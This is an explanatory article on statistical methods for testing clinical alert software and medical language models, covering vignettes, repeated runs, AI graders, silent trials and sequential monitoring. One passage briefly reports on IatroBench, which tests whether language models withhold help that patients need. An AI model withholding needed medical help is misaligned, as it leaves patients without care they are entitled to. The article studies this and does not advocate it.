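The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals. Co and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how each hospital configured the software, so many had probably turned alerts off. Some would have had good reasons, since staff would find it hard to work with every possible alert switched on. But a hospital that relied on the 94% figure would have been badly misinformed about its own system. It could find that out with an afternoon of testing, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

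### Written patients for language models

Testers can't list a language model's rules and check them one by one, so they often test it on written patient cases, known as vignettes. In *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2024) put 61 prescribing errors into 23 vignettes from 12 specialties. They adapted the errors from a Singapore hospital's incident reports, and a panel of senior pharmacists and doctors supplied the correct answers. GPT-4, with access to drug references and hospital guidelines, found 31.1% of the errors by itself, while junior pharmacists who used it found 54.1%.

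The team had also built a more elaborate version of the tool. It found more errors but raised so many false alarms that only 32% of its warnings were right, compared with 41% for the simpler version they chose. Both percentages would probably be lower on a real ward. The vignettes were heavily enriched with errors, at nearly three per patient, and a ward with mostly sound prescriptions would have far fewer.

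*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a larger version of the study, used 91 errors in 40 vignettes and a newer model. Pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model, while the model alone found 51%. The differences were not statistically significant. Only 29 of the errors could have caused serious harm. Pharmacists with the model caught 19 of those, or 66%, with an exact confidence interval of 46% to 82%.

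The vignettes were more useful for locating a weakness. When the error was a wrong dose, pharmacists did worse with the model (43%) than without it (52%). The sample is small, but a hospital could investigate this before letting pharmacists rely on the model for doses.

Some test sets have no safe cases. All 30 medication vignettes in *SafeMed-R1* (2026) contain at least one hazard, so they can't be used to measure how often a model would flag a safe prescription.

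### Why ten runs are not ten patients

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so testers often run each case several times. Counting every run as a separate case can be misleading, as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) shows. In January 2026, the team tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 vignettes, asking how urgently each patient needed care. Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race, sex and access to care, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion of the symptoms, giving 960 answers in total.

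They report that the tool undertriaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. The 64 answers cover two emergencies: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each appeared in 16 versions with test results and 16 without. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

If those had been 64 separate emergencies, the Wilson interval for the error rate would run from 40% to 63%. But Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the tool on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and it got all 128 answers right. Adding those answers gives 33 errors in 192, or 17%, which is far outside the interval even though only the choice of emergencies changed.

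Suppose a model always recognizes sepsis in 80% of patients and always misses it in the other 20%. Ten runs on one patient will then give either 10 of 10 or 0 of 10, and neither score is anywhere near the true sensitivity. In general, for c patients with r runs each,

variance of the measured sensitivity = B ÷ c + W ÷ (c × r)

B is the variance between patients in the chance of detection, and W is the average variance between runs on the same patient. More runs per patient reduce only the term that contains W. If the true sensitivity is 80%, B and W add up to 0.16. The next table uses B = 0.12 and W = 0.04.

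| Test | Total runs | Standard deviation of the measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient, 10 runs | 10 | 35 points |
| 10 patients, 1 run each | 10 | 13 points |
| 10 patients, 10 runs each | 100 | 11 points |
| 100 patients, 1 run each | 100 | 4 points |

Adding ninety patients to a test set of ten cuts the error in the estimate by about two-thirds, but ninety extra runs on the original ten hardly reduce it. Repeated runs would be as informative as new patients only if every patient were equally hard to detect.

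Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave their own asthma case to several other models, 25 times in each of two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer in its own words, but in none of the 25 when it had to choose a letter from A to D. Counting each run as a patient would give an exact confidence interval for sensitivity of 86% to 100% with free-text answers and 0% to 14% with letter answers.

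The advantage of free-text answers found in the 25 runs on one asthma patient did not hold across all 60 of the original vignettes. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran six models on the full set, free-text answers to patient-style messages were correct slightly less often than answers to the original prompt (78.7% against 81.8%).

Repeated runs measure consistency. Ong and colleagues ran their 2024 tool three times and found an accuracy of 35.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. The tool was repeatable, but its accuracy was not known to within a point. With 61 errors, the confidence interval is roughly 25% to 48%, even before allowing for several errors sharing a vignette.

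### AI graders

When a language model answers with a paragraph, a grader has to decide whether the paragraph counts as a warning. Testers with hundreds of answers often use another language model as the grader. They compare a sample of its grades with human grades and, if the two mostly agree, trust the rest.

In further simulations for evalstats, Arawjo compared equally good systems using AI graders with various biases, and found that high agreement did not reliably prevent false differences. For graded scores, such as one to five, the risk of finding a false difference was often highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 (1 is perfect), a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". The risk returned to its normal level only above 0.99. For yes-or-no grades, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at an agreement of 0.81, when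 the intended rate was 5%.

A likely reason is that when a grader makes few random errors, even a small bias looks like a real difference. For example, AI graders tend to prefer longer answers, so the longer of two equally good alerts could score higher.

Arawjo also gives a non-medical example with real data. Six AI models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average agreed with human graders at 0.66, which is considered "substantial". A standard test on the AI grades showed a highly significant difference between the topics (p = 0.00019), but human grades for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

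The remedy is called prediction-powered inference. Humans grade a random sample of the answers, and the tester uses it to estimate the AI grader's bias and remove it:

corrected score = AI score on all answers + (human score − AI score on the sample)

Suppose an AI grader marks 180 of 200 written hazards, or 90%, as caught by an alert. Clinicians then regrade a random 40 of the 200 answers. The AI grader had counted 36 of the 40 as caught, but the clinicians count only 32. The AI grader overcounted by ten percentage points, so the corrected figure is 80%. The interval around that figure must also include the uncertainty in the bias, which is estimated from only 40 answers. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each system compared. Even if the AI grader agreed with the clinicians on all 30 answers, it could still be wrong about nearly one answer in ten.

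Human grades also have problems. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor to grade 24 difficult answers without seeing the grades from two AI models. Of the 23 answers they could compare, the doctor agreed with both models on only four. In a follow-up on 15 disputed answers, the doctor mostly interpreted the advice the same way as at least one of the models, but disagreed with the answer key about what the patient needed. Written cases have no later diagnosis that could settle such disagreements.

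### What written cases can prove

A single miss on a realistic case disproves the claim that an alert never misses, whoever wrote the case. One asthma patient in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 15 of the 16 versions of this case that had no test results. This is enough to show, without a sample of real patients, that the tool could miss this kind of emergency.

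A fixed set of cases can also reveal damage after a software update. If a rule-based alert caught all 50 written hazards before the update and catches 49 afterwards, the update has broken something. With a language model, the tester has to allow for random variation. Repeated runs are the right method here because the question is about one particular case. Suppose the model caught a hazard in 10 of 10 runs before the update and 4 of 10 afterwards. If the update had made no difference, six misses in 20 runs would all fall after the update only about once in 185 times.

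A reused test set becomes less useful if vendors can adjust their software to pass it. For this reason, the Leapfrog Group gives every hospital a slightly different test, but this variation makes a change in one hospital's score harder to interpret. A hospital could take that test and also keep its own private set of cases that never changes.

Written cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate among patients, because they were not sampled from patients. A physician wrote the 60 scenarios in *IatroBench* (2026) to test whether language models withhold help that a patient needs, and dropped those that only one model failed in pilot tests. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses that models share, but the failure rate depends on which scenarios the physician kept.

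A confidence interval around a score on written cases is meaningful only if the tester drew the cases at random from a larger set. The Leapfrog Group draws its orders from a bank of questions. If a hospital's system caught 30 of 50, an exact interval of 45% to 74% would be a fair estimate of its score on the whole bank, but not of the share of dangerous prescriptions it catches on the wards.

### Covering hazards and estimating rates

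*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that researchers have tested medical language models on patients they selected, not on the patient who arrives "undifferentiated, frightened, and only half able to say what is wrong". It holds that a decision to deploy such a model requires evidence from patients who arrive this way.

Defenders of written cases can accept this and reply that covering the hazards and estimating a rate are separate aims that need separate tests. A random sample of 1,000 stays has only an 18% chance of including an event that occurs once in 5,000 stays, so it usually won't show how the alert handles that event. According to the same paper, high average performance has hidden rare but serious harm, which is a good argument for testing rare dangers deliberately.

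The reply is right, but a published percentage makes the two aims easy to confuse. "Undertriaged 52% of emergencies" sounds like a rate among patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues could have avoided most of the confusion by first listing the results for each condition: the tool usually missed the asthma attack, sometimes missed the ketoacidosis, and handled the stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and torn aorta correctly.

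Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, tried to serve both aims with one set. They sampled 50,000 of the 3.2 million assessments that Germany's urgent-care service recorded in a year, sorted similar ones into 514 groups and produced a vignette of a typical patient for each. Each vignette is weighted by the size of its group, so if software fails on one that represents 300 of the 50,000 assessments, the tester can count the failure as roughly 0.6% of contacts. To keep rare emergencies in the set, the team included even very small groups if they consisted entirely of emergencies.

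The weights give only a rough rate, because software that handles the typical patient correctly may fail on others in the same group. Rare problems can still be left out. The vignettes lack 20 of the 121 recorded symptoms, and each of those 20 appeared in fewer than 0.5% of the sampled assessments. Seidel and colleagues say medical experts still need to review the vignettes before use. Those experts could then add by hand any dangerous problems that are missing.

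But experts can write test cases only for the dangers they think of. Anyone who overlooked paused prescriptions when writing the Rotterdam dosing rules would probably have overlooked them when writing a test. Brand and Krens found the gap in real patients' records, which is a good reason to take at least some test cases from records, even when the aim is only to cover hazards.

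## The case for a small test followed by monitored use

The problem with paused prescriptions in Rotterdam came from one hospital's software, and another hospital will have different gaps. Many hospital AI researchers conclude that no test before launch can establish how an alert will perform at a particular hospital. They would start with a small test, run the alert silently on live patients, show it to a few clinicians, and keep checking it for as long as anyone uses it.

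*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to expect a model's results to differ between places: patients vary, measurement methods vary, and both change over time. Steyerberg also wrote the textbook behind the rule of 100 events, so a researcher can favour large tests and still think that no test is final.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before launch and regularly afterwards, as software companies routinely do with machine-learning models. A model that predicts readmissions depends partly on how a hospital organises its care, so they would question how one could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence,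 in context*, also argue for local evaluation and present CANAIRI, a collaboration on trials of medical AI.

Results from the Epic Sepsis Model support their argument. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems that had each tuned the model's second version on their own past patients, and its positive predictive value still ranged from 13% to 26%.

But a small hospital can't learn much about sensitivity from its own patients. Suppose an alert catches 80% of events elsewhere and only 60% here. In a local test on ten events, it would catch five or fewer, few enough to raise suspicion, only 37% of the time. So "replaced" is too strong for small hospitals, which still need larger studies from elsewhere. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* offers a sensible compromise, with local tests and a silent trial for a model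 that one hospital will use, and validation across several hospitals if the model is to spread.

### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, the software runs on live patients while the hospital hides its alerts from the people treating them. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe it as a bridge between developing a model and testing it in patient care. A careful one has six steps:

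1. The hospital fixes the software version, the alert threshold, the definition of the event and the result that would count as a pass.
2. It connects the software to live records and stores every prediction with the time.
3. Clinicians treat patients as usual, without seeing the predictions.
4. After enough time for the event to have happened, reviewers who haven't seen the predictions decide which patients had it.
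5. The team compares predictions with events, and counts how many alerts a day clinicians would have received and how often data were late or missing.
6. If the team changes the software, it tests the new version on new patients.

Live data can reveal problems that don't show up in old records. For example, a stored record includes every laboratory result from the stay, even those that arrived hours too late for the alert to use.

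According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran silently for six months in 2024. Because the model predicted length of stay, the hospital could use all 1,052 admissions to test it. An alert for an event that occurs in 1% of admissions would have had only about ten events to test it on.

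### Silent trials in practice

Kwong and colleagues, at a children's hospital in Toronto, built software that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its sensitivity was 92% and its specificity 69%.

The silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and included 150 patients, 45 of them with an obstruction. The software flagged every kidney, so sensitivity rose to 100% and specificity fell to 0%. It would have passed any test that set a minimum only for sensitivity.

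The children in the trial were younger than those in the original data, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side barely improved the model's performance. The main cause of the poor performance was the image format. The original images were JPEG files, and many of the new ones were unprocessed PNG files. When the team processed the new images and saved them as JPEGs, the C-statistic rose from 0.51 to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 202 new patients, in which the model had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

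A far smaller trial would have exposed the fault. If the true specificity had been 69%, the software would have flagged all of the first five children without an obstruction only about once in 350 trials. Confirming the repaired model's sensitivity is harder. Kwong and colleagues report an interval of 93% to 100% from 75 observations of obstructed kidneys, but those observations came from only 28 patients. Even if the model had detected the obstruction in all 28 patients, the exact lower limit for its sensitivity would be 88%.

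A more recent trial found a milder decline. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that reads clinical notes for harmful immune reactions to treatment. The system ran silently on 884 notes from May to July 2025. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.76, lower than its score on old records. The paper attributes the decline to changes in how clinicians wrote notes and in the mix of patients. The trial produced 31,824 judgements, but each note accounted for 36 of them, so the number of notes is a better measure of the trial's size.

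### From silence to limited use

A silent trial can't show what clinicians will do with an alert. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), known as DECIDE-AI, covers the next stage, in which a small number of clinicians use the software and it affects real care. It compares this stage to phase 1 and phase 2 drug trials, which test safety in relatively few people before a large phase 3 trial. Vasey and colleagues also want researchers to study the users, since an alert's benefit depends on how they respond to it.

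Gary Collins, a statistician who helped develop the minimum sample sizes, also helped write the DECIDE-AI guideline. It treats early live use as preparation for a large trial, so it gives little support to a hospital that plans to skip the trial.

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on AI in reproductive medicine, recommends using the pilot to check whether alerts reach the right person, why clinicians override them and what happens when the software fails. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for language models, with stopping criteria set before a limited rollout. It notes that providers release new versions and organisations change their prompts, so a hospital may no longer be running the version it tested.

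### How slowly events accumulate

A hospital with 4,800 stays a year and an event rate of 1% sees about four events a month.

| Events | Exact interval if the alert catches 80% | One hospital | Ten such hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% to 97% | 2.5 months | About a week |
| 30 | 61% to 92% | 7.5 months | About three weeks |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 25 months | 2.5 months |

If the hospital updates the software once a year, it will see only about 48 events with each version. Pooling events with nine other hospitals is much faster, but the result is an average to which each hospital has contributed only about ten events. If the hospital expects performance to vary between sites, it can't simply use that average as its own figure.

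The hospital can use the pooled result as a prior instead. Suppose it gives the evidence from elsewhere the weight of 20 events at 80% sensitivity, and its own alert then catches only 4 of 10 events. The expected sensitivity is (16 + 4) ÷ 30, or 67%. This estimate is more reasonable than either the 80% from elsewhere or the 40% from ten local patients.

Another way to save time is to measure something that happens sooner or more often than the event itself. *AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials can use an earlier outcome if it is correlated with the one that matters. But the correlation has to be strong. In the Australian study of drug interactions, only about one in 200 potential interactions harmed a patient, so a count of potential interactions would have revealed little about harm.

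### Checking after every event

The 5% risk of error in an ordinary 95% interval applies to a single look at the data. A hospital that monitors an alert by recalculating the interval every month, so that it can act as soon as the interval excludes an unacceptable sensitivity, runs a higher risk. For data that follow a bell curve, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance that at least one interval excludes the true value to about 19%, and if the looks continue indefinitely, this is certain to happen.

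The mathematician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a look after every event. The tester chooses a good sensitivity and a bad one, here 90% and 70%, and accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. A running score starts at zero:

- each event caught adds ln(0.9 ÷ 0.7), or 0.251
- each miss adds ln(0.1 ÷ 0.3), which is −1.099
- the test ends in favour of 90% when the score reaches ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or 2.944, and in favour of 70% when it reaches −2.944

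The alert passes if it catches the first 12 events, which brings the score to 3.02, and fails if it misses the first three, which brings the score to −3.30. If it misses one event along the way, it needs 17 catches to pass, and if it misses two, it needs 21.

The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the results so far at 90% sensitivity and their probability at 70%. The limit of 2.944 corresponds to a ratio of 19. If the true sensitivity is 70%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 19 is at most 1 in 19, or about 5%, however many times the hospital checks the score.

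The test takes roughly 20 to 25 events on average if the true sensitivity is 70% or 90%, or five to six months at four events a month. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 40 events, or ten months. An alert with a true sensitivity of 80% could get either verdict, after about 35 events on average.

Passing shows that the results fit a sensitivity of 90% much better than one of 70%, but it does not establish that the sensitivity is 90%. Even a perfect score in an ordinary test planned for 12 events would have an exact lower confidence limit of only 73.5%. A pass may be enough to justify keeping the alert on, but it does not justify advertising 90% sensitivity.

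Wald's test also stops once it reaches a decision, while an alert may stay in use for years. For continuous monitoring, statisticians often use a cumulative-sum chart, which reverses the signs so that misses raise the score and catches lower it. The score never goes below zero, so a long run of good results can't cancel out a sudden run of misses. With both methods, someone has to look for events among patients who had no alert.

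### When treatment hides the event

Once clinicians can see an alert, its accuracy becomes much harder to measure. Suppose the alert correctly warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient never meets the definition of sepsis. The record then shows an alert with no event, as it would for a false alert.

On the imaginary ward, 100 of 10,000 stays would include an event if nobody intervened. The alert fires in 80 of those stays and in 495 others. The next table shows what the hospital would measure if the alert led to treatment that prevented some of the 80 events.

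| Share of the 80 events prevented | Recorded events | Measured sensitivity | Measured positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 13.9% |
| A quarter | 80 | 75% | 10.4% |
| Half | 60 | 67% | 7.0% |
| Three-quarters | 40 | 50% | 3.5% |
| All | 20 | 0% | 0% |

If S is the true sensitivity and q is the share of correctly flagged events that treatment prevents,

measured sensitivity = S × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − S × q)

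If an alert had a true sensitivity of 90% and doctors prevented three-quarters of the events it flagged, its measured sensitivity would be 69%. Wald's test would most likely end in favour of 70%, and the hospital might switch off an alert that was saving lives. Retraining on these records, as Youssef and colleagues recommend, could also do harm, because the model would learn that patients with early signs of sepsis often stay well.

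The definition of the event can cause an error in the opposite direction. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered a body-fluid culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts both steps for a patient whose organ failure has another cause, the patient could be counted as septic and the alert as correct.

They found that sepsis rates stayed similar to past rates after the second version of the Epic model went live. This might suggest that treatment hid few events. But all four health systems had already used alerts from the first version, so they were comparing two alerts. The two kinds of error could also have cancelled each other out.

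Staff don't see the new alert during a silent trial, so it can't prompt treatment that hides events, which is a strong reason to run one before launch. Treatment prompted by an older alert can still hide events. *Evaluating the Utility of a Clinical Sepsis AI Tool* reports a preliminary trial in which SAFE-WAIT, a tool that looks for sepsis in emergency waiting rooms, predicted it earlier than an existing alert. In any such comparison, some patients treated because of the old alert may never become recorded cases.

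After launch, the cleanest solution is to withhold some alerts at random and compare patients whose clinicians saw the alert with those whose clinicians did not. Withholding one alert in ten would affect only about eight true alerts a year on the ward, so the comparison would take a long time. Withholding alerts would also be hard to defend once staff trusted them. Clinicians can instead read flagged patients' charts and judge whether the danger was real when the alert fired. That takes more work and relies on their judgement, but it doesn't automatically count a prevented event as a false alarm.

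### Objections to learning on live patients

Critics object that early errors harm patients. Wald's test gives a rough estimate of how many extra events would be missed. If the true sensitivity is 70%, the test takes about 20 events on average, and the alert misses about six of them. An alert with a sensitivity of 90% would have missed two. So the hospital discovers the fault after about four extra missed events. These patients are worse off than they would have been with no alert only if staff had become less watchful.

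Defenders can add that waiting can also harm patients, which is a good reply when the alternative is years of collecting cases. But it isn't a reason to skip the silent trial, which would have caught the Toronto fault without any clinician acting on a wrong prediction. The comparison with drug trials is also imperfect, because volunteers in a phase 1 trial agree to take part, while hospitals don't generally ask patients before they switch on an alert.

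Staffing is a bigger problem. If the imaginary ward's hospital reviewed all 575 alerts and 1,000 silent stays each year, at five minutes a chart, monitoring one alert rule would take about 11 hours a month. At that rate, monitoring 20 rules would require more than one full-time reviewer.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of American hospitals, which 51% answered. Among those that used predictive AI in 2024, 79% reported that they had evaluated or monitored models after launch. Only 58% had done so for all or most of their models, and 18% answered "don't know".

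These figures probably overstate how well hospitals evaluate their models. The chief information officer typically answered the survey, and a single check after launch would have counted the same as continuous monitoring. The results also depend on how researchers count the answers. For 2023, Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, while the trade publication MedTech Dive cites a study of the same year's survey in which 61% of hospitals with such models had evaluated them. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check accuracy locally, and they tend to see the fewest events.

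Language models may reduce the work of monitoring. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) tests a group of them on monitoring commercial software that detects bleeding in the brain. The models read the radiologist's report on each scan, which serves as the reference standard. The paper also cites an earlier project in which GPT-4o reviewed 332,809 such reports from 37 radiology practices. No hospital could afford to pay doctors to reread that many. The method suits brain bleeds because the blood is already visible on the scan, so later treatment can't hide it. It would work less well for a sepsis alert, which is meant to prevent the outcome being monitored. The researchers excluded ambiguous reports, which a person at the hospital would still need to read.

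The hardest objection to answer is that hospitals rarely withdraw alerts, because monitoring does little for patients if hospitals don't act on bad results. Several studies had found that the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model performed poorly, and Epic released a replacement in 2022. Wong and colleagues found the new version better at every threshold and every site. Yet in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

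Even people who check their alerts can be slow to recognize a bad result. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports on an alert tested at a hospital in Wigan, England. During three months of live use, covering 2,625 patients and 86 events, 60% of its most urgent "red" alerts were right. When the team extended the period to 11 months, the figure fell to 39%. The team describes performance as consistent, mainly because the alert remained more than three times as precise as the hospital's standard warning score, which also got worse.

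Some of that fall may be due to chance. Red alerts caught 14% of the 86 events, or about 12. If the team counted each alert once, the 60% came from about 20 alerts, with an interval of 36% to 81%. The event rate also fell from 3.3% to 2.8%, which alone would have lowered the 60% to about 56%. If staff acted on the alerts, they may have prevented some events, which could explain part of the rest.

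A limit set before launch would have prevented much of this argument. If the hospital had decided that a predictive value below 50% required a review, the 39% result would have triggered one, whatever the cause. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system whose performance leaves its predefined limits. Someone still has to enforce the limit, so a hospital could also set each alert to switch off on a fixed date unless a named person has checked the latest results and renewed it.

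## Whether test results carry over to patients

All four views assume that the test cases are like the patients the alert will later be used on. A confidence interval can't show whether that is true, because it accounts only for chance variation. Mistakes in how testers choose, check or count the cases cause bias, which pushes the result in one direction and can make even a very precise estimate badly wrong. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US regulator's advice to medical device manufacturers, warns that adding more subjects does not reduce bias.

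### Sixty scores from twelve patients

The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a hospital can collect thousands of scores from a few dozen patients. Like repeated runs of a language model on one case, they add much less information than new patients would. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of scores per patient, and ρ is the correlation between scores from the same patient, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the total number of scores by the design effect gives the number of independent patients that would provide the same precision.

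Suppose a test uses 60 scores, five from each of 12 septic patients, and scores from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, so the 60 scores provide as much information as 20 independent patients. If 48 of the 60 scores triggered the alert, an exact 95% interval that treated them as separate patients would run from 68% to 89%. With the same 80% rate in 20 patients, or 16 of 20, the interval runs from 56% to 94%. Collecting more scores from the same 12 patients hardly helps, because even a thousand from each would provide less information than 24 independent patients.

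Clustering is the strongest objection to requiring a minimum number of events, because a tester with too few patients can reach the minimum by counting repeated scores from the same patients. The FDA guidance avoids this problem by assuming one sample per patient. Testers with repeated scores can calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole patients rather than individual scores.

The choice of unit can also change the estimate itself. Tuttle and colleagues found a C-statistic of 0.86 for the Epic model using one score per hospital stay, and 0.62 judging the scores hour by hour. For patients who developed sepsis, the per-stay method used the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. Software on a live ward can't do that, because nobody yet knows when sepsis will begin. When the team also silenced the alert for eight hours each time it fired,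 as many hospitals do, the C-statistic fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

### Clear cases and healthy controls

Testers who need events quickly may pick patients with unmistakable illness and compare them with healthy people. This inflates specificity, because healthy people rarely set off an alert. It also inflates sensitivity, because obvious cases are easier to detect. Clinicians already know this from experience, as Montori, Wyer and colleagues note in *Tips for learners of evidence-based medicine*.

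Suppose an alert detects 95% of advanced sepsis cases and 60% of early ones. On a ward with equal numbers of each, its sensitivity is 77.5%, but a test on advanced cases alone would give 95%. Suppose also that it does not fire for 99% of healthy volunteers but does not fire for only 85% of patients with other serious illnesses. Over 9,900 stays without sepsis, there would be 99 false alerts at the volunteers' rate and 1,485 at the patients' rate.

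In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, researchers measured the effect across 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. They summarised each study's accuracy in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) ÷ (false positives × false negatives)

A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. In studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, the ratio was 4.9 times as high as in studies without this flaw. An increase of that size would raise 16 to 78, the ratio for a test with a sensitivity and specificity of about 90%. However, the confidence interval around 4.9 ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the researchers could not rule out that the design had no effect. They had firmer evidence that a milder fault, using data collected in the past, raised the ratio by a factor of 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2). Only one of the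 487 studies had no design faults.

Later comparisons have found both higher and lower performance in studies that included healthy controls. In *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, a review of a blood test, the C-statistic was 0.90 in trials that included healthy controls and 0.85 in trials that did not. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of software for detecting dying bone in the hip, sensitivity was 89% in eight studies with healthy controls and 95% in four studies whose controls had other diseases. Those groups of studies probably differed in many ways besides their controls.

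A comparison within one study is more convincing. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports a silent trial of the second Epic model at nine hospitals in and around Boston, with 198,494 encounters. The C-statistic was 0.89 overall. But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only about 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, the C-statistic was 0.75. The software and the definition of sepsis were the same for both figures, so most of the difference comes from including patients who were easier to distinguish from those with sepsis.

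The biggest weakness of tests on selected and written cases is that the tester decides how obvious each case is. Testers can reduce this problem by including early and atypical events, and patients who look as if they might have the event but don't.

### Checking too few silent patients

An alert fires for 100 of 1,000 patients, and reviewers find that 20 of the 100 have the event. They don't have time to read the other 900 charts, so they check a random 10% of them and find two more events.

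| | Alert fired | Alert silent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
| Patients checked | 100 | 90 |
| Events found | 20 | 2 |
| Estimated events among all patients | 20 | 20 |

If the reviewers count only the events they found, the alert caught 20 of 22, a sensitivity of 91%. But each patient they checked who had no alert represents ten such patients, so the alert probably missed about 20 events, and its sensitivity is about 50%. Statisticians call this error verification bias. It also makes specificity look too low. Specificity is 88 of 168, or 52%, among the checked patients, but the corrected figure is 880 of 960, or 92%.

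The diagnostic odds ratio is 11 with or without the correction, because the two errors cancel out. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that studies relying on this ratio can overlook biases that affect sensitivity and specificity in opposite ways. The small effects measured for some design faults may therefore be misleading.

The corrected sensitivity depends on only two missed events, so it could be anywhere from 22% to 89%. The correction also fails if, among patients who had no alert, the reviewers check those who worry them most instead of a random sample.

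Hospitals that launch an alert early and then monitor it are the most likely to make this error. Staff routinely look into fired alerts but have no reason to investigate patients for whom no alert fired. A hospital that reviews only fired alerts finds no missed cases, so it will always measure a sensitivity of 100%.

### Errors in the reference standard

Even if reviewers check every patient, their method of identifying events can be wrong. Suppose the imaginary ward has 100 true sepsis cases among 10,000 stays. Using a checklist, reviewers identify 95 of them but also label 2% of the other stays as sepsis, which adds 198 false cases. About two-thirds of the 293 recorded "events" are therefore not sepsis.

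Suppose an alert has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 95%. If its errors are unrelated to those of the checklist, it will fire for 76 of the 95 real cases and about 10 of the 198 false ones, so its measured sensitivity will be 86 of 293, or 29%. But the alert and the checklist may both rely on the same laboratory results and be wrong about the same patients. If the alert fires for all 198 false cases, its measured sensitivity will be 274 of 293, or 94%. Testing a million patients would reduce the random error in these figures but would not bring them closer to the true 80%.

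The Boston researchers tested the Epic model against three definitions of sepsis in the same patients. They calculated the predictive values at thresholds that balanced sensitivity and specificity.

| Definition | Main use | Septic encounters | C-statistic | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |
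| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |

Every definition had thousands of events, so chance explains almost none of these differences. A vendor could truthfully quote a C-statistic of 0.94 or a predictive value of 11.4%, but no single definition gave both.

Requiring a minimum number of events doesn't ensure that the events are labelled correctly. Researchers usually reach very large numbers by having a computer apply a checklist to the records, since reading 198,494 charts by hand is impractical. The Boston team checked its computer queries and definitions against 35 randomly chosen records. If the checklist is poor, 100 events that clinicians have confirmed may be more useful than several thousand that a computer has labelled.

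### Thresholds chosen on the test data

When a hospital chooses the alert threshold after seeing the test scores, that choice guarantees part of the test result. Suppose it sets the threshold at the lowest score among ten septic patients. The alert will then catch all ten, even if the scores are random numbers. The next septic patient has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below all ten, so the expected sensitivity for new patients is about 91%. If the scores are poor, the threshold will be very low and false alerts will be common.

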